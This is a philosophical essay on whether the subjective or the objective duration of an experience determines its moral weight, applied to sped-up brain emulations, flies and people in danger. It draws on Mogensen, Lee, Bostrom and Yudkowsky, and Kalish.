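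The result is the opposite for a headache whose length depends on processes inside the mind. One that lasts a subjective hour takes an objective hour at *s* = 1 and 3.6 seconds at *s* = 1,000. By the principle, the headache is equally bad at both speeds. If objective duration counts, speeding up the patient would reduce the suffering almost as much as a painkiller would.

### The welfare in a faster history

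The principle would supply the premise about moral weight that the argument from a uniform speed-up lacks. Let *E* be how good or bad life feels to someone at a given moment, with pleasure positive and pain negative. The welfare in a stretch of life is then

∫ *E* d*τ* if subjective duration counts, or ∫ *E* d*t* if objective duration counts

Because d*τ* = *s* d*t*, the second total equals the first divided by *s*. Suppose a year of ordinary life is worth one unit. For a person who lives through all of it, a subjective century at *s* = 1 is worth 100 units whichever duration counts. At *s* = 1,000 it is still worth 100 units if subjective duration counts, but only 0.1 if objective duration counts. The inhabitants of a simulated world would not notice the speed-up, and would remember the same hundred years, whichever duration counts.

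On the objective count, a faster pace can change how much lives are worth without changing anything that people experience or decide. It reduces the weight of suffering as much as that of happiness, so a hundred subjective years of torture at *s* = 1,000,000 would be as bad as 53 minutes of it at normal speed.

The two counts also favour different uses of a computer. Running 1,000 people at *s* = 10 produces as much subjective life as running 10,000 people at *s* = 1, but only a tenth as much objective life. At the extreme, the objective count favours running huge numbers of contented minds very slowly. Ignoring memory requirements, a computer that can run one person at human speed can run a million at a millionth of that speed. In a calendar year, each of them would live through about half a subjective minute, yet on the objective count each would have a full year of happiness, which is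 hard to believe.

Counting subjective time has uncomfortable results too. If subjective duration counts, a clock hour of pain for one mind at *s* = 1,000,000 is as bad as a clock hour of equally intense pain for a million humans. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds that could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. Speed is one reason they give why such minds could have most of the welfare in the future, as the philosopher Andreas Mogensen notes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025).

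Under relativity, observers who move relative to one another disagree about how long a pain lasts. Mogensen (2023), in the working paper that preceded his article, argues that the relevant duration for the objective count is the one measured by an ideal clock travelling with the sufferer, on which all observers can agree. An astronaut who comes back younger than her twin has lived through less objective and less subjective time, because her watch and her thoughts slowed down together relative to the earth. Her case therefore can't help us choose between the two measures.

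### Time that seems long and minds that run fast

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish subjective time from felt duration with the example of a stimulant that makes thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has. They doubt that the drug makes the brain's basic computations much faster, and think it probably makes the brain spend less time on each thought before jumping to the next.

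People in accidents report more dramatic distortions of time. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, felt that the car took five minutes to stop, despite knowing it took seconds. If the brain sped up at such moments, we might expect people to see changes that are normally too quick to notice, just as a faster film camera captures more pictures per second. Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman (2007) expected this when they tested people's vision during a frightening free fall but, as Mogensen reports, found no evidence of it.

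That result is evidence against one explanation of the slow-motion effect, but it concerns vision and doesn't rule out faster thinking. In the 1970s, Noyes and Kletti interviewed people who had been in life-threatening danger, and most said that their thoughts had sped up. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila suggests that people in danger see no more snapshots than usual but feel that each lasts longer, which gives them more time to examine it. Such self-reports can't show whether anyone was thinking faster, or by how much.

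Animals differ in how finely their vision divides time. A light looks steady once it flickers fast enough, and the frequency at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. Mogensen puts this at about 60 flickers per second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Assassin flies need 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response, whereas human light receptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain.

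The researcher Jason Schukraft has raised the possibility that some animals live through more subjective time than we do, so that we underestimate the welfare in their lives by measuring them in clock time. If flicker-fusion frequency measured subjective time, a fly would live through three to six subjective minutes in each of ours. But a flicker test measures how well an animal tells visual events apart, and an animal might see faster changes without thinking faster or feeling more pain per second. The free-fall result is another reason for caution, because it shows that time can seem to slow down with no measured gain in visual resolution.

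An emulation on a faster computer differs from both the frightened human and the fly because every process in its brain speeds up by the same factor.

| Case | Speed of thought | Fineness of vision in time | How fast the surroundings seem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in sudden danger | Perhaps faster than usual | No measured gain | Slow |
| Fly | Unknown | Three to six times a human's | Unknown |
| Emulation at *s* = 1,000, watching our world | 1,000 times a human's | Up to 1,000 times a human's | 1,000 times slower |
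| Emulation at *s* = 1,000, in an equally fast world | 1,000 times a human's | 1,000 times a human's | Normal |

With a fast enough camera, this emulation could see one of our lamps flicker even at almost 60,000 times per second. A lamp simulated in its own world would look steady at 60 flickers per subjective second, as lamps do to us. In one of our minutes, the emulation has as many sensations and thoughts as a human has in 16.7 hours, so it is not misjudging how long the minute lasts. It also gets hungry, bored and tired on the same schedule if its makers have simulated those things.

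### Mogensen's two accounts of felt duration

Mogensen argues that, on the most plausible accounts of what subjective duration consists of, it doesn't matter in itself. He grants that it seems to be what matters, since it is natural to judge how well your life goes from your own point of view.

He first sets aside beliefs about duration. Someone who has been in pain for six minutes is no better off for believing that it was five. Psychologists have found that, for tones of up to half a minute, people's feelings about how fast time passes are unrelated to their estimates of how long the tone lasts. Depressed people feel that time drags, but they estimate durations about as accurately as anyone else. So if experienced duration matters to welfare, it must be a feature of the experience itself. Philosophers call this feature felt duration.

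Felt duration is hard to compare between kinds of mind, because time seems to pass at a normal rate for a human, a hummingbird and a fast emulation. Mogensen therefore looks for what changes in a person when time seems to slow down, and asks whether the normal level of whatever changes might differ between minds.

One candidate is the speed of thought relative to outside events. Arstila and the philosopher Ian Phillips use this to explain why accidents can seem to happen in slow motion. Suppose two people have equally intense pains that last ten seconds, but one has many more thoughts and memories in that time, so her pain seems to last much longer. Mogensen finds it intuitively clear that the faster thoughts alone don't make her pain worse. They could still make her suffer more, for example by drawing her attention to the pain, but he would count that as a change in intensity.

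A defender might answer that the speed of thought matters because felt duration consists of it. Mogensen replies that we have only a hazy grasp of felt duration before we analyse it. If our best analysis turns out to describe something unimportant, the haziness probably made felt duration seem more important than it was. He also doubts that anyone can count thoughts across very different minds. Psychologists measure human working memory in "chunks", such as a familiar word or date, but have no precise definition of a chunk even for humans.

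The other candidate is the number of separate moments, or frames, in an experience. Some experiments suggest that consciousness updates at intervals, like a film, even though it seems continuous. People looking at a spinning disc in steady light sometimes see it turn backwards, as wheels do in films. In a study by Herzog and colleagues, small sideways shifts in a stream of lines cancelled each other out when they fell within the same window of time, but not when they fell in different windows, even if they were closer together. If each frame feels equally long, more frames per second means more felt duration.

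Mogensen does not think we can compare pains just by counting their frames. A mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it would have no frames, infinitely many, or one long one. None of these would allow a sensible comparison between its pains and ours. He therefore looks for a reason why more frames would make a pain worse, and finds two possibilities.

The first is that a mind with more frames would feel brief peaks that a slower mind averages out. Suppose a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8, and its badness is the square of its intensity. A mind that feels each peak suffers an average badness of (4 + 64)/2 = 34, while a mind that blurs the two intensities into a steady 5 suffers 25. But this gives no reason to think that a steady pain gets worse with more frames, and it is a guess that a slower mind would average out the peaks.

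The second possibility is that we are unconscious between frames without noticing it. If a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and the gap after it *y* milliseconds, extra frames could fill the gaps with more pain. The most this could multiply the pain by is

1 + *y*/*x*

If frames last 20 milliseconds and gaps last 30, a fast mind's pain can be at most 2.5 times as bad in this way, however fast the mind runs. For it to be a million times as bad, our own consciousness would have to fill only a millionth of our waking lives, or about 0.06 seconds of a sixteen-hour day. This would also be a reason to care about objective duration, since the pain gets worse only by taking up more clock time.

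Mogensen admits he can't prove that no better theory exists, and describes his argument as a challenge to anyone who thinks one does. He doesn't claim to have shown that objective duration counts either. In the working paper he also took seriously the idea that neither subjective nor objective duration matters fundamentally, and that long pains are worse for some other reason. His argument removes a common justification for multiplying the badness of fast digital minds' pain by their speed, but it leaves open how bad that pain is.

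His example of racing thoughts is also a poor match for an upload, because it speeds up the thoughts that accompany the pain but not the pain itself. In an emulation at *s* = 1,000, the pain speeds up too, so a toothache that throbs once a second in a human throbs a thousand times per objective second. Faster thoughts alongside a pain may well not make it worse, but a thousand times as many throbs still could.

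### The same life at different speeds

In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) asks you to choose between two sessions of equally intense pain, each an hour long by the clock. Before one of them, someone will double the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that hour will be just like two ordinary hours of pain. Lee thinks common sense favours the session without the speed-up.

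Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) gives a simple argument for that choice. It starts from the principle that two experiences have the same intrinsic value if having one is exactly like having the other. So if five minutes of pain can be exactly like ten minutes of pain in which time seems to pass twice as fast, the two must be equally bad. An opponent can reply that the longer experience contains more pain, since we could describe it as 600 one-second pains and the shorter one as only 300. Vacchablogga answers that more pain is worse only if everything else is equal, and here the pace of the experience differs.

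In Mogensen's more detailed version, tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. After she dies, people use the recording to simulate her life several times, taking under an hour on one machine and decades on another. If consciousness doesn't depend on what a mind is made of, each copy has exactly Simone's experiences. This might suggest that all these lives feel equally good, and therefore that clock time can't matter.

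He replies that whether the copies can tell their lives apart depends on which moments of those lives we compare. If we compare them by the time since each simulation started, one copy may be dying while another is still a baby, and they could easily tell the difference. If we compare them by stage of life, we have already assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

We could instead call two experiences indistinguishable if there is some way to pair up their moments so that they match. Mogensen rejects this with the case of a mind that has almost no memory and feels only one steady pain. If we pair each time *t* in one second of this pain with 2*t* in two seconds of it, the two experiences match at every moment, but the two seconds are still worse.

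Mogensen's example shows that matching moments don't guarantee equal amounts of pain. But the mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so it does twice as much processing in two seconds as in one. Someone who counts subjective time would also say the longer pain is twice as bad. Simone's copies all do the same amount of processing, which is why their case seems different. Mogensen's example therefore undermines an argument for counting subjective time, but it isn't a counterexample to that view.

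Another argument that Simone's copies are equally well off is based on what a computation is. The standard mathematical model, the Turing machine, specifies the order of steps but not how long they take. If minds are computations, speed should then make no difference to how a life feels. Mogensen answers that time isn't shown to be irrelevant just because the model leaves it out. Conscious experience takes place in time, and a complete theory of it would have to explain how. He is right that we can't learn what matters about pain from an omission in a model, but the omission doesn't show that time is relevant either.

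### How to measure an amount of experience

Lee agrees with Mogensen that something is wrong with the ordinary idea of felt duration, but for a different reason. He denies that an experience has any length of its own apart from clock time. Part of his evidence is the oddball effect, an illusion in which one different image in a series of identical ones seems to last longer than the others, although it doesn't. If the whole of experience had a single subjective length, everything else at that moment should seem to stretch too. But Pariyadath and Eagleman found that when an odd sound seemed longer, a light flickering at the same time did not seem to flicker more slowly.

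Lee concludes that a long experience has a felt length only in the sense of how long it seems to have lasted when we look back on it. He concedes that this makes pain hard to measure, because memory is a bad guide to how much pain there was. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues found that people judge a past pain mostly by its worst moment and its end, and even prefer a longer pain to a shorter one if the extra part is milder.

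His conclusion is a bigger problem for comparing humans with flies than for comparing two runs of one emulation, because a human and a fly have no shared unit of experience. Two runs of the same program go through the same states, so even without a general way to measure experience, we can say that one run gets through an hour's worth of Simone's life in 3.6 seconds. The speed factor is therefore well defined for emulations, but this doesn't show that it matters morally.

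Kalish, in *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain why subjective duration would count. One example is an arcade game in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that lets the player live an entire human life in a few minutes. If you woke up to find that your life so far had been one round of such a game, Kalish doubts that you would accept that all your joy and suffering had counted for only a few minutes. Living those decades in the game would also seem to matter more than merely being given false memories of them, even though you would wake up in the same state of mind.

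Kalish agrees with Mogensen that counting frames won't help us measure subjective time. If extra frames sped up a person's experience while the rest of her brain ran at its old speed, she might experience a conversation before it took place. Frames could therefore affect subjective time only if the speed of thought changed with them. But Kalish argues that Mogensen dismissed the speed of thought too quickly. When we imagine thinking faster, we usually picture only some thoughts racing. If all our thoughts sped up, including those involved in perception, they would no longer seem to race, and the world would seem to slow down. Kalish suggests that the person who has the pain would then have sped up.

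The proposal depends on whether morality starts from amounts of welfare in the world or from the people whose welfare it is. Someone who starts from amounts can add up pain over clock time. Someone who starts from people should ask how much pain happens to how much of a person's life. If *T* measures how far that life has advanced, the total is

∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

where *T*′ is the rate at which the life advances. For an emulation at constant speed, *T*′ is just *s*. A pain of intensity 5 that lasts one objective minute then adds up to 5 at *s* = 1 and 5,000 at *s* = 1,000, although it is no more intense at any moment.

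According to Kalish, Mogensen responded that we might identify with our feelings at least as much as with our thoughts. If so, the stream of thoughts may be the wrong measure of how far a life has advanced. Kalish finds this credible, but replies that feelings may have a rate too. A brain at half speed takes twice as long to process the same quantity of a hormone. We might therefore measure feelings by how much of the underlying process occurs rather than by how long it takes.

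An opponent could instead compare pain to the light from a lamp, which gives out twice as much light if it stays on twice as long at the same brightness. Pain would then be a level that the brain maintains, rather than something it gets through, as in Kalish's comparison. We can't tell by introspection alone which comparison is right.

Computers that pause are a problem for the comparison with a lamp. Suppose the owner of an emulation in pain halves its speed by making the computer alternate between working and idling for equal periods, a thousand times a second. If the emulation feels nothing while the computer is idle, the slower run contains no more pain than the faster one, even if we measure pain in objective time. But an emulation slowed to the same speed by slower chips, without pauses, would suffer for twice as long. Two copies with the same thoughts at the same times would then have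 different amounts of pain because of a detail of their hardware.

If the emulation feels pain while the machine is idle, there seems to be no reason why a longer idle period would end the pain. An owner who paused the program on Friday evening, while the emulation was in agony, would have caused two days of agony by Sunday evening in a mind that hadn't changed. A defender of objective duration could answer that consciousness needs some minimum rate of activity, but would then have to say what the rate is and why. Counting subjective time avoids the problem, because a pause adds nothing to it. This seems to be enough reason to favour subjective time for emulations, but not for flies, because nobody knows how to measure their speed factor.

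Kalish lists several unsolved problems in the draft, including steady mental states like the one in Mogensen's example and the possibility that the part of the mind that sets the pace of consciousness is not the part that makes time seem slow. Kalish still refuses to trade one ordinary second of agony for half a second that lasts a million subjective years, even without a principle to justify this.

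People who run fast minds may have to act before philosophers agree. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability *p* that subjective duration counts, and otherwise goes by objective duration. Taking a minute of human pain as the unit, the expected badness of an equally intense minute at speed factor *s* is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 1,000, the result is about 101. Even someone who thinks Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle is probably false would then have a strong reason to help the fast mind first. At *s* = 1,000,000 the result is about 100,000, so a small probability that the principle is true can determine almost every such choice. Many people consider this a flaw in the reasoning.

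Some precautions work whether we measure pain in subjective or objective time. If the owner saves a suffering emulation to disk and switches off the computer until the technician arrives, the emulation feels no pain in the meantime.
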